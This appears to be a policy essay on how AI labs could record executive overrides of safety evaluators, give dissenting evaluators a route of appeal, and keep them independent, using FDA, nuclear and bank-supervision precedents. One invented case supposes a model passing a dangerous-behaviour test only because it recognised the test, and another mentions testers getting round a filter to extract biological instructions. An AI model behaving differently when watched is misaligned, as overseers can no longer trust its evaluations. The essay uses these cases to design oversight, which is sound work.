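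Marks still widened the approval in 2024, in a second *Center Director Decisional Memo* that gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. He relied on other measures from the same trial, in which treated boys got up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster than the placebo group and covered ten metres 0.42 seconds faster. The FDA had approved other Duchenne drugs based on timed tests like these. For patients who could not walk, he had movement scores from only six people and no placebo group, but he reasoned that the treatment should work in the same way.

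The timed tests are evidence, though weaker than they look. A trial that measures many things gives a failed drug several chances to seem successful, which is why researchers name the main measure in advance. Because Marks published his reasoning, readers can also check his arithmetic. He argued that the gains mattered to patients because rising speed improved by 0.4 rises per second, well above a published minimum of 0.023 for a meaningful change. But the confidence interval in the same memo runs from 0.02 to 0.07, so the figure should almost certainly have been 0.04. That is still above the minimum, but by a factor of less than two instead of seventeen.

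In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. The FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments in July, then let it resume supplying patients who could walk. In November, about 17 months after Marks's decision, the agency added a black-box warning and removed the approval for patients who could not walk, which was the part of his decision with the least evidence. Marks had written that safety data for these patients were limited.

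The argument about patients who can walk continues. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing Elevidys in July 2025. In January 2026 Sarepta reported that treated boys had declined more slowly over three years than similar untreated boys from other studies, the kind of comparison the FDA's reviewers had distrusted. Elevidys was still on sale in July 2026, but Fidler (2026) reported in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* that sales were falling.

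### How often FDA officials disagree

Disagreement inside the FDA is common. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents, 2011–2015* (MacGregor et al., 2020) searched the published reviews of 174 new drugs and found disagreement over about a quarter of them. It covered only approved drugs, so it could not count cases in which managers refused a drug that reviewers supported. Many disputes are also between reviewers, so a manager who settles one has to decide against somebody. Centre directors reject the view of a whole team much less often. Unger believed in 2016 that Woodcock might be the first to overrule both a review team and an advisory committee on whether a drug worked.

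Officials have also recently overruled reviewers to restrict a product's use. Vinay Prasad took over Marks's former centre in May 2025. That month the FDA approved Covid vaccines from Novavax and Moderna only for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with a health condition that raised their risk. Memos published in July showed that Prasad had overruled reviewers who supported approval for everyone aged 12 and over. He argued that healthy younger people had too little to gain.

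In February 2026 Prasad's centre refused to review Moderna's application for a new flu vaccine. STAT, a medical news outlet, reported that Prasad had overruled his staff. The FDA reversed the decision about a week later and accepted the application. Because the FDA has to publish its reviews only when it approves a product, the public learned of the staff's objections from the press. An official can therefore overrule reviewers with less scrutiny when rejecting a product than when approving one. A rule for AI should cover decisions to block a model as well as decisions to release it, because a government might block a model for political reasons after its own testers had found it safe.

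### Whether having to write restrains anyone

Woodcock and Marks both had to give reasons for their overrides, and this requirement didn't stop them. Some governments have a stricter rule that lets a minister overrule an independent official only through a formal act that others will see.

| Power | What the minister must do | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Directive to the Bank of Canada (1967 law) | Give the governor a written order, in specific terms and for a fixed period; publish it at once and put it before Parliament within 15 days | Never |
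| Order to the Reserve Bank of Australia (1959 law) | Put the order, the government's reasons and the bank's own statement before Parliament within 15 sitting days | Never |
| Direction to a senior British civil servant who objects to spending | Give the instruction in writing; the government normally publishes the letters and sends copies to the National Audit Office | Roughly 100 times since 1990, with nearly 20 in 2020 |

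The Canadian and Australian records suggest that publicity can be a strong restraint. In 2024 the Greens, a minor party, demanded that Australia's treasurer use his power to overrule the central bank and cut interest rates, and he refused. But a minister who overrules a central bank also risks the governor's resignation and a fall in the currency, and few other decisions carry such immediate penalties. Ministers may also get their way in private, and nobody can count how often that happens.

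British ministers use their power much more readily. Many of the 2020 directions were uncontroversial, because officials could not show in the usual way that emergency pandemic spending was good value. Others looked bad afterwards. In 2015 ministers directed an official to pay £3 million to Kids Company, a children's charity, which closed within about a week of receiving the money. In 2022 the home secretary, Priti Patel, ordered her department to proceed with a plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda after the department's top official objected that the evidence did not show the plan was good value. It cost about £700 million, and only four people went, all voluntarily. Both projects went ahead despite the officials' written objections, but Parliament knew which officials had objected and which ministers had overruled them.

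Requiring people to write down their reasons for an override probably restrains those who would be embarrassed by them, but it does much less to restrain people who are sure they are right, as Woodcock and Marks seem to have been. They also had a sympathetic audience, since many families wanted the drugs. No one outside the FDA had to receive their memos before the approvals took effect. A lab's chief executive would be in a similar position on launch day. The written record should therefore reach people who can stop the release, in time for them to do so.

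### The case for overriding evaluators

Evaluators can be too cautious. Woodcock told the FDA's advisers that reviewers work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but often give little thought to the opposite mistake, rejecting one that works. Patients suffer most of the harm from that mistake, and a boy with Duchenne can lose the ability to walk during a two-year delay. AI evaluators have similar incentives. People will blame them if a model they passed helps someone make a weapon, but hardly anyone will blame them for holding back a model that would have found a security flaw in a hospital's software.

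Someone also has to make the decision and answer for the result when evaluators disagree or when the choice depends on more than their tests. In Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Aftermath FDA Staff Still Working Together Califf Says*, Califf defended the FDA's hierarchy, saying it exists for a reason.

These arguments are weaker for an AI company than for the FDA. Woodcock did not profit from eteplirsen, while a lab's chief executive usually profits from a launch. The families who wanted eteplirsen had accepted its risks for their own sons, but a dangerous model could harm people who never chose to use it. Executives should still be able to overrule evaluators, provided they must give specific reasons and someone else checks how the decision turned out.

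### An override record for a model release

The record below would fill the gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lets leaders reject a safety recommendation without writing down why. In this invented case, a lab tested whether users could bypass a model's safeguards and obtain dangerous biological instructions. The lab's rule allows at most two usable answers to 50 test questions. The testers got nine in the first test and three in a second, after the lab added a filter.

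| Field | What it must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The evaluators' signed conclusion, word for word | "Fails. With the new filter, testers still got usable answers to 3 of 50 questions. The limit is 2." |
| Author | The lead evaluator, and whether they have checked this record | Dr Okafor, who corrected one figure on 8 March and still disagrees with the release |
| Decider | One named person | M. Lindqvist, chief executive |
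| Grounds | Every reason, including commercial ones | Only vetted businesses will get access, and none works in biology. Waiting six weeks would lose a $40 million contract. |
| Evidence | What supports the decision and what counts against it | For: identity checks on all customers. Against: with only 50 questions, the true success rate could be anywhere from 1% to 17%, and testers had one day to attack the new filter. |
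| Conditions | Limits on the release, and what would end it | At most 200 customers. Staff review flagged biology conversations daily. Access ends within 24 hours if any customer gets a usable answer. |
| Expiry | When the override lapses, and who can renew it | 9 April. Only the board's safety committee can renew it, after a new test with 200 questions. |
| Recipients | People who get the record before release and can act on it | The safety committee, the embedded evaluators and CAISSI, on 9 March. No release before 12 March. |
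| Publication | The date, and what the public version omits | 12 March, without the test questions or the method of getting round the filter |

Commercial reasons belong in the grounds field because Woodcock's memo omitted Sarepta's finances. Lindqvist may be right that the contract is worth a small risk, but directors can't judge that if the record mentions only identity checks. Okafor sees the draft because even a careful decision-maker can leave out the most important number, as Califf did.

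The expiry date is probably the most useful field. Eteplirsen's approval had no end date, so Sarepta lost little by finishing the required trial late. The Elevidys trial did finish, but the official who had predicted a benefit also decided whether the trial had confirmed it. In the example, the override ends unless the safety committee renews it, and Lindqvist has no vote on renewal.

An executive might avoid the form by accepting the finding but reading the rule narrowly, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, and then denying that there was an override. The lead evaluator should therefore decide whether a release contradicts the finding, and the lab shouldn't release the model until someone has signed the record. The lab should require the nine-field form only for findings about severe harm, because people would soon fill it in without thinking if a quarter of releases needed it. It should use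 a shorter version when an executive holds back a model that the evaluators passed.

### What must stay confidential

The lab should withhold details that would help an attacker, including the test questions, the method that beat the filter and any weakness it has not yet repaired. It should also withhold customers' names and the identities of junior evaluators. One member of the eteplirsen review team spoke to the dispute board only on condition of anonymity. The lab should name the lead evaluator and the decider because they hold senior positions.

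Commercial secrecy needs tighter limits because it can hide evidence about safety. In the published version of Unger's appeal, the FDA blacked out part of a passage about "a closely related drug", just before Unger warned that serious side effects might emerge with eteplirsen. The FDA marked the redaction with the code for trade secrets and confidential business information. Readers can't tell whether the missing words described harm to patients.

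The safety committee, the embedded evaluators and the lead evaluator should always receive the full record. A government institute should receive it too if its staff have the necessary clearance, although CAISI and its British counterpart would need the lab's agreement to see it unless a law required disclosure. Similarly, when the British government has to keep a ministerial direction on spending secret for a time, the head of the National Audit Office still gets a copy.

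The public version should always include the evaluators' conclusion, the name of the person who made the decision, the main reasons and the expiry date. In the invented case, the public would learn on 12 March that the model had failed a biology test and that Lindqvist had released it to 200 businesses anyway. The lab could publish the rest once it had repaired the filter. It should need the safety committee's approval to withhold anything for more than 90 days, and the committee should hear from Okafor before deciding.

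## Giving dissenting evaluators a route of appeal

An override record shows that an evaluator objected, but it doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision. It also doesn't help a junior evaluator who thinks the lead evaluator has wrongly passed a dangerous model. Both evaluators need a *dissent channel*, a formal procedure that lets staff appeal a decision to someone above their immediate manager. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two, one for use before a decision and one for after.

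### The NRC's two channels

Many NRC documents need the recorded agreement, or "concurrence", of several people before a manager signs them. The NRC's (2020) rules let an employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed such a document refuse to concur and explain why on a form. The employee's supervisor adds comments. An executive senior to the signing manager then appoints a coordinator, who agrees a summary of the dispute with the employee and drafts a written answer if the employee wants one. The document goes back to everyone who must concur, with the form attached, and those who had already agreed can change their minds. The manager normally can't sign until the executive has approved the answer.

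Once the NRC has adopted a position, any employee who still disagrees can file a *differing professional opinion*. Under the NRC (2023) rules, it goes to a panel, normally of three people. The employee may supply a list of candidates, from which one member is chosen. The chair usually works in a different office and can't be the employee's supervisor or the supervisor's boss. The panel advises the head of the office that issued the disputed document, who makes the decision. An employee who loses can appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's top staff official, or in some cases to the commissioners. The appeal does not require a second panel.

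| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Employees who worked on the draft | Employees and contractors, though only employees can appeal |
| Who reviews | A coordinator whom the executive picks | A panel, normally of three |
| Who decides | The executive, and then the manager who signs | The head of the responsible office, then the executive director or the commissioners |
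| Time allowed until March 2026 | No fixed limit | A target of 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal |
| The disputed decision | Normally waits | Stays in force |
| What the public sees | The form, if the employee asks and managers agree | The case file, on the same terms |

A weakness of the second channel is that the official who decides usually runs the office whose position is in dispute, much as the head of the FDA's drug centre judged her own side of the eteplirsen dispute. The first channel catches a disagreement earlier, before anyone has had to defend the decision in public. But if the employee eventually agrees to the document, its official copy doesn't mention the objection. The form stays on file, and a later reader would have to know to look for it to learn what changed the employee's mind.

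### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant that Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs on the California coast. In 2008 scientists discovered a fault, the Shoreline, about 600 metres from the reactors. PG&E estimated in 2011 that the Shoreline and two other nearby faults could shake the plant with a peak acceleration of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. The plant's original safety analysis had assumed a maximum of 0.4 g. But before licensing the plant in the 1980s, the NRC had accepted a separate evaluation for a 0.75 g earthquake on the Hosgri fault, a few miles offshore.

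Peck argued that PG&E had to show that the plant's safety equipment could withstand the newly estimated shaking under the stricter rules of the original analysis, or get its licence amended. He thought the reactors should shut down until it had done so. In early 2012 he refused to concur in an inspection report that did not reflect this view. His managers issued it anyway, and that October the NRC told PG&E that it could treat the Shoreline fault as a milder version of the Hosgri earthquake. Peck filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013.

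The dispute was about whether the Hosgri evaluation could replace the original one. Peck pointed out that the Hosgri evaluation used more lenient engineering assumptions, for example about how much shaking buildings and pipes absorb. A plant that passes at 0.75 g on lenient assumptions might fail at 0.7 g on strict ones. The panel answered that the NRC had knowingly accepted the Hosgri evaluation, that the new faults would shake the plant less than the earthquake covered by that evaluation, and that there was no significant safety problem. The head of the reactor office agreed with the panel in May 2014. Peck appealed, and the executive director, Mark Satorius, rejected the appeal that September. By then the Associated Press had published a leaked account of the dissent. The NRC released the case file after closing the appeal.

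Later studies mostly support the NRC on safety. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the agency made all US plants reassess their earthquake risk. PG&E's new estimates again exceeded the original 0.4 g analysis, so the company had to study the risk in detail. In January 2019, NRC staff concluded that the plant needed no further changes. That conclusion doesn't settle Peck's argument about what the licence required. The channel did give him a reasoned answer from people outside his chain of command, and it gave the public a file in which to compare the two sides. But the answer took almost 14 months, while the reactors kept running, so it would have come very late if Peck had been right about the danger.

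### Fear of filing

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission file about ten objections a year or fewer, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. This may be because informal discussion settles most disputes, as the rules intend, or because people are afraid to file.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) concluded that the process generally worked as intended, but that some staff hesitated to use it, apparently out of fear. The auditors interviewed 43 people who had filed or handled non-concurrences, and 70% of them misunderstood their own rights or duties. Both channels together had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. The auditors confirmed that several employees had received lower performance scores in the rating period right after they filed, but could not show that filing was the reason.

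NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes an internal study of reprisal that drew on two decades of staff surveys. The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, but it barely changed after 2009. In the 2015 survey, about a third thought that using either channel harmed a person's career, and a fifth had heard of someone who met a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. About 15% said they would not use the channels, most of them because they feared the consequences.

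The study also surveyed people who had filed differing opinions, but the NRC blacked out the results, saying that the groups were so small that respondents could be identified. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists obtained an uncensored page and reported in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018) that everyone who answered the 2016 survey of filers had experienced some negative consequence. He acknowledged that "everyone" might have been one person. His stronger point is that the NRC demands better of the plants it regulates, under a policy it adopted in 2011 partly because of Davis-Besse, and has intervened at plants where smaller groups of workers were afraid. The NRC's study found the data inconclusive but treated perceived reprisal as no less important than actual reprisal, because an employee who expects punishment may keep quiet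 whether or not it would follow.

The NRC acted on seven of the study's nine proposals, according to its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*. The most useful was probably a neutral fact-finding process for employees who believe managers punished them for filing.

Evidence on whether filings change anything is harder to find. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, recommended that the NRC track which filings "made a positive difference", so the NRC evidently wasn't doing so, and no reliable success rate seems to be public. Harrison gathered more than 400 concerns about the two channels. People who had filed mainly doubted that the reviews worked, while the managers who decided the cases mainly complained about the time they took. Many interviewees agreed that the NRC should keep the channels even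 if no filing ever changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. That is a fair reason to have a channel, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide whether filing is worth the risk.

### The March 2026 changes

In March 2026 the NRC sided largely with the managers. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that non-concurrences used to take 59 business days and that the agency now aims to finish them in 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff rank filings by importance to safety and give more resources to the more important ones. They don't reopen questions the agency has already answered. Those assigned to a case work on nothing else until it is finished.

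Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that the agency had been slow and that many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant". Congress had also told the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act, to keep the delay from a dissent in proportion to the dissent's importance for safety. President Trump's May 2025 order to overhaul the agency added to the pressure. But Harrison had already recommended a lighter process for minor or repeated objections in 2018. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) also lists improving both channels among the topics of a workshop of former commissioners, managers and staff.

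King said the changes would not make reviews less thorough, and cited two trial non-concurrences that took an average of 7.5 business days. Two cases can't show that, especially as neither tested the slower channel. Under the NRC's 2023 rules, a panel had 75 business days just to write its report, and the channel "should not result in a schedule-driven process". Ranking objections by safety significance can also prejudge them. Peck and his managers disagreed about whether the new faults were significant, so whoever ranked his objection would have had to settle much of the dispute before the review began.

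Having reviewers drop their other work is the best change, because it speeds up the review without reducing the hours they spend on the case. The new targets don't address the filers' complaint that the reviews were ineffective.

### Banks can appeal, but only against harsh findings

In bank supervision, the formal right of appeal belongs to the bank. Since 1994, Congress has required each federal bank regulator to let banks appeal important findings, including ratings, to an official who does not report to the person who made them. National banks can appeal to the ombudsman of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The Federal Reserve lets banks appeal twice, each time to a panel of its own staff who had no part in the finding.

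The FDIC has changed its appeals system repeatedly. In 2021 it moved appeals from a committee of senior officials to an independent Office of Supervisory Appeals, and in 2022 it brought the committee back. In July 2025 it proposed restoring the independent office, with reviewers experienced in banking as well as supervision, and adopted the plan in early 2026. A bill in Congress would go further and create a single review office outside all the regulators.

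These reforms may well correct unfair ratings, and an independent reviewer is better than a committee of the examiner's superiors. But nobody outside the regulator can appeal a rating that is too lenient, and depositors can't even see the ratings, which are confidential. An examiner who disagrees with a lenient manager can at most use an internal procedure for divergent views, if the regulator has one. Examiners who want to avoid being reversed therefore have a reason to be lenient with banks. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Comptroller's office proposed limiting examiners' formal criticisms mostly to problems that could materially harm a bank's finances. Under such a rule, an examiner who noticed poor management early might have no formal finding to defend.

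AI evaluation is developing the same bias. Labs usually see an outside evaluator's draft before publication and can dispute anything that makes a model look dangerous. Nobody has a matching right to dispute a conclusion that the model is safe. An appeal procedure for AI should therefore be open both to evaluators overruled by an executive and to evaluators who think a colleague was too lenient.

### What AI staff can use now

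No frontier lab is publicly known to have a procedure like the NRC's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee use the company's general policy on raising concerns to report breaches of the framework or question how the company applies it. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's scaling policy, staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. These channels work best for reporting broken rules. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads all the evidence and honestly reaches a conclusion that a tester thinks is wrong, it hasn't broken a rule, and the tester has no right to a second opinion from an independent panel.

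The law mainly protects people from punishment for reporting.

| | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
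| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The company, regulators or Congress |

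SB 53 would protect an evaluator who reasonably believed that a model could help someone start an epidemic, even if the managers sincerely disagreed and nobody had broken a law. The danger must amount to a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The act probably would not protect an evaluator who merely thought that 40 test tasks were too few. It covers only employees, so it leaves out embedded evaluators from organisations such as METR.

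SB 53 comes closest to requiring a reply. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter. A model can launch and be replaced within a quarter, so directors could learn of an objection too late to act on it.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, so an evaluator could reasonably report that an assessment was too poor to meet that duty, although a difference of judgment alone is not a breach. That claim becomes weaker the harder it is to say what a competent assessment looks like.

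The US bill would protect much the same kind of disagreement as SB 53, but it would also cover contractors and apply in every state. Republicans and Democrats introduced it together in May 2025, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Evaluators at the US government's own testing centre are federal employees, so whistleblower law already covers them if they report a breach of law or, in the words of the NRC study's summary of that law, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

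None of these laws covers ordinary professional disagreement, and Carmen Segarra lost her lawsuit against the New York Fed because her dispute was of that kind. The laws also don't require a lab to reconsider a release, so an evaluator could keep their job, and even win damages, while the model they objected to stayed on sale.

### Designing an appeal for a lab

The reviewer should not report to anyone who made the disputed decision or will profit from it. A lab could copy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's three-member panel and let the objector nominate one member, but at least one other should come from outside the company, since senior staff at a lab usually own shares in it. The panel should report to the board's safety committee.

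A pause matters more for AI than for most of the NRC's work, because a lab can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, whereas a regulator can still close a reactor. When an objection concerns a finding about severe harm, the release should wait for the panel's decision, as an NRC document normally waits until a non-concurrence is addressed. Objections to routine findings needn't delay a release.

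The review panel should have about ten business days to finish, with reviewers working on nothing else. That is close to the NRC's new target, but so short a deadline is less worrying here because the panel would start from a signed finding and saved test transcripts. If the panel misses the deadline, the release should stay on hold until the safety committee votes to lift the pause. Otherwise, managers could get the release through by keeping the reviewers busy.

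An outside recipient should get each objection on the day the evaluator files it. The US State Department's Dissent Channel, which diplomats have used since 1971 to challenge foreign policy, has no such recipient. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports in *Stifling Dissent* (2020) that dissenters generally get a reply within 60 days but cannot appeal, and that replies often restate the existing policy. The department has also resisted giving dissents to Congress. A lab should send each objection to its board's safety committee and its embedded evaluators, so that more than one body knows if managers ignore it.

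Suppose a junior evaluator believes that a model passed a test for dangerous behaviour only because it recognised the test. The lead evaluator disagrees and signs a pass. Two days later, the junior evaluator files an objection with three transcripts in which the model seems to mention being tested. The panel has two weeks to read them, question both evaluators and order a few new tests. If the model behaves just as well when the test is better disguised, the release goes ahead, but if it behaves worse, the safety committee has evidence it would not otherwise have seen.

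The strongest argument against a route of appeal is that it could delay releases. A lab that releases a model every few weeks could spend much of the year in appeals. A right to pause a launch also gives one employee a great deal of power. Some objectors will be wrong, and others may simply oppose the product.

The State Department's channel, like the NRC's channels, has usually received no more than about ten filings a year. A lab should expect more, because those channels don't normally let a single employee hold up something as valuable as a model launch. To limit the delay, it could allow one pause per release, require all objectors to file within three days of the signed finding, and exempt urgent security repairs. Appeals would then delay a release by at most about two and a half weeks, unless the panel ran late or the safety committee upheld the objection.

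Each year, a lab should also publish how many objections staff filed and how many changed a finding or a release, which the NRC apparently failed to track. Someone outside the evaluators' chain of command should compare objectors' performance ratings and promotions with those of their colleagues for at least two years. The NRC's auditors found lower scores only after employees complained, and by then nobody could tell what had caused them.

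## Keeping evaluators independent over time

An appeals process helps only evaluators who still want to object. After years of testing the same company's models, people can stop wanting to, even if no one has threatened them. The lab's records would then look reassuring, with signed findings, few disputed edits and no overrides.

### How capture happens without orders

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a review of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), lists conditions that make capture more likely. Examiners who deal with the same bankers for years come to value the relationship, and they may avoid decisions that would damage it or start to share the bankers' outlook. An evaluator who spends a year beside a lab's safety team can likewise come to see the lab's unsolved problems as the team does, as difficult research that well-meaning people are working on. That view may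 be right, so the evaluator has little reason to notice the change.

Banks can also offer examiners attractive jobs. An examiner who hopes for one has a reason to avoid making enemies at the banks, even without striking a bargain with anyone.

Overseers get much of their information from the company they oversee, which makes it hard to stay sceptical. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They criticised the report's reasoning, but could hardly have discovered a fact it left out.

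Evaluators also learn from how people receive their work. Suppose a manager returns three strongly worded findings, each with a week's worth of questions, and accepts a milder one the same afternoon it arrives. The manager may simply be careful with serious claims, but the evaluator learns that mild findings cause less trouble. The deference that David Beim found at the New York Fed may have begun this way.

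A captured evaluator may sincerely believe a softened finding, so questioning the evaluator won't reveal much. A better test is to have another evaluator judge the same company by the same rules. US bank supervision has unintentionally provided such a test since the 1990s.

### One bank, two sets of examiners

In 1994 Congress tried to reduce banks' paperwork by letting state examinations replace some federal ones. Since then, many state-chartered banks have alternated between federal and state examinations, usually 12 or 18 months apart. Both sets of examiners apply the same rules and rate banks from 1 (best) to 5. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the confidential ratings that federal and state examiners gave from 1996 to 2010.

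A fixed schedule decided which examiners inspected a bank each time, so Agarwal and colleagues could compare each bank with itself under both sets of examiners. Without that schedule, comparing regulators would be misleading, because a bank chooses its regulators when it chooses its charter. If weak banks preferred lenient regulators, nobody could separate the regulator's effect from the bank's condition. One bank might happen to be in trouble when the federal examiners arrived, but thousands of banks would not repeatedly get worse at the federal turn by chance.

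| Banks that alternated between state examiners and | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve | 73% | 35% |
| The FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| Either | 62% | 45% |

Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners, making 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. On average, a bank's rating worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after the next state visit. The gap was widest in the management rating, which depends most on the examiner's judgment. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when it was the federal examiners' turn, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

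The leniency may have done harm. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. Banks with a gap one standard deviation wider were about 40% more likely to get into severe difficulty later. These correlations don't prove that lenient examiners caused the trouble.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that state examiners were most lenient, compared with federal ones, when local unemployment was high, probably because they worried about local jobs and lending. States that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. Measures of state corruption explained none of the difference. The hope of a job in finance didn't seem to explain it either, because state examiners were tougher in states where more of them later moved into finance.

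In an earlier draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) attributed part of the gap to capture. State regulators, whose fees rise with a bank's size, were especially lenient with large banks. In the 2013 version, they reported the same pattern but noted that large banks also employ more people and are harder to examine.

The later version rules out less than it seems to. Its test of job-seeking compares whole states, so it could miss a few examiners who did favours for a future employer. The study also measures examiners' quality by how many moved into finance, but good examiners may be both tougher and more employable. An examiner who spares a bank to protect local jobs has still favoured a local interest, even if nobody offered a bribe. Still, the study shows convincingly that competent people who apply the same rules to the same bank reach different conclusions depending on who employs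 them.

### The revolving door

Other studies disagree about whether the prospect of an industry job makes overseers more lenient. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced bank regulators' careers through published CVs and found that more of them left for private jobs in periods of intense enforcement, which is hard to explain if banks mainly reward leniency. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) studied 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator. Those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the agency had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively. Both results suggest that employers were hiring for expertise.

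*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who went to work for a company they had rated inflated its ratings before they moved, but not those of the other companies they covered. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found something similar at the US patent office. Examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient with other firms that might have hired them.

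These results are compatible, because an overseer with many possible employers gains from a reputation for skill, while one with a particular employer in mind gains from pleasing it. AI evaluators are closer to the second case, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and an evaluator may test most of them.

### Safeguards at the OCC

When the Government Accountability Office reviewed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agency had rules against the most direct inducements. Staff could not normally own bank shares. An examiner who had worked for a bank could not take part in its examinations for two years, and one whose spouse worked there could not work on any part of the bank's corporate group. The senior examiner of a large bank could not take pay from that bank for a year after leaving the agency. Senior managers could join a bank at once, but could not lobby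 the OCC on its behalf for a year.

The most useful safeguard was a check on examiners who left for a bank they had recently examined, in which a colleague who covered a different bank reread their work for signs of favouritism. Between 2015 and 2017, 86 departing employees told the OCC that they were going to banks or related companies. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or from the bank's officials. The agency carried out 16 checks and found a possible ethics violation in one. It skipped the check for three people who had worked on matters involving their new employer within the previous year, including an examiner who left seven months after taking part in a review of that bank.

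Other safeguards depended on people's memory and honesty. The OCC relied on employees to mention their conflicts of interest, so supervisors didn't have to check for them before assigning someone to an examination. At the Federal Reserve, by contrast, the scheduling software automatically raised an alert about conflicts. From 2011 to 2017, OCC ethics officials made 3,622 decisions about which banks individual staff must avoid, and nearly half had no comment explaining them.

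Bankers could also bypass the examiners by going to OCC executives. Six of the 69 staff whom GAO interviewed said that some executives preferred to deal with a bank themselves and might not tell the examination team. The OCC regarded such contact as a normal part of supervision and didn't require executives to record it. To judge the overall risk of capture, it tracked only the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners rotated. At the time, it accepted one of GAO's nine recommendations and disagreed with five. GAO looked for weak safeguards rather than captured examiners, so its review can't show how much harm these gaps did.

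### The cost of distance

Keeping examiners at a distance would prevent many of these relationships, but examiners learn things through close contact. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much, using 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each rating from the company's previous rating, its accounts and, where available, its share price. These predictions explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. They treated the rest as the examiner's own contribution, a mixture of private information and judgment.

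Actual ratings differed from the prediction by an average of 0.219 of a grade. The difference was about 15% smaller when the examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the bank than when it was within 25 miles, and about 12% smaller when the examiner worked remotely. When the examiner was both distant and working remotely, it was roughly a third smaller. Visiting in person mattered most at companies without publicly traded shares, about which outsiders know least. A frontier lab is in a similar position, because the most important facts about an unreleased model are rarely public.

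Beyhaghi and colleagues conclude that examiners located closer to a bank pick up "soft" information, such as how managers respond to a difficult question. The distance effect persisted when different examiners rated the same bank, which supports that conclusion, but the effect of remote work became much weaker in that comparison. They measured only how far ratings departed from the prediction, not whether the departures were correct. A nearby examiner who had become too friendly with the bank would also give ratings that departed from the prediction.

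They also found that examiners differ persistently in toughness. An examiner who had been a full grade harsher than predicted at other banks was about a quarter of a grade harsher at the next one. Replacing an examiner therefore changes the standard as well as ending a relationship. Examiners also become tougher or more lenient together. Ratings were unusually lenient during the 2007–2009 financial crisis and in the years before the 2023 bank failures, and they were harshest in 2014. Some of this may only reflect ratings reacting slowly when a bank's accounts change fast. The whole profession could also have relaxed at once, which rotating examiners would not fix.

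### Resident nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets inspectors work closely with a nuclear power plant, but only for a limited time. It normally assigns at least two resident inspectors to a plant, who live nearby and work there every day. The NRC pays them, forbids them to own shares in nuclear power companies, and has long limited their stay at one plant to seven years. Having two residents lets the NRC replace one at a time, so it doesn't lose all its knowledge of a plant at once. Specialists from its regional offices also inspect particular systems, and the residents' managers visit partly to check that the residents have stayed objective.

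Seven years is a generous limit, given that a New York Fed employee described capture setting in within three weeks. But some people still speak up after years in one post. Michael Peck had been at Diablo Canyon for about five years when he challenged his managers over the plant's earthquake risk, and he probably needed that time to learn its licensing history in such detail.

### AI evaluators' ties to the labs

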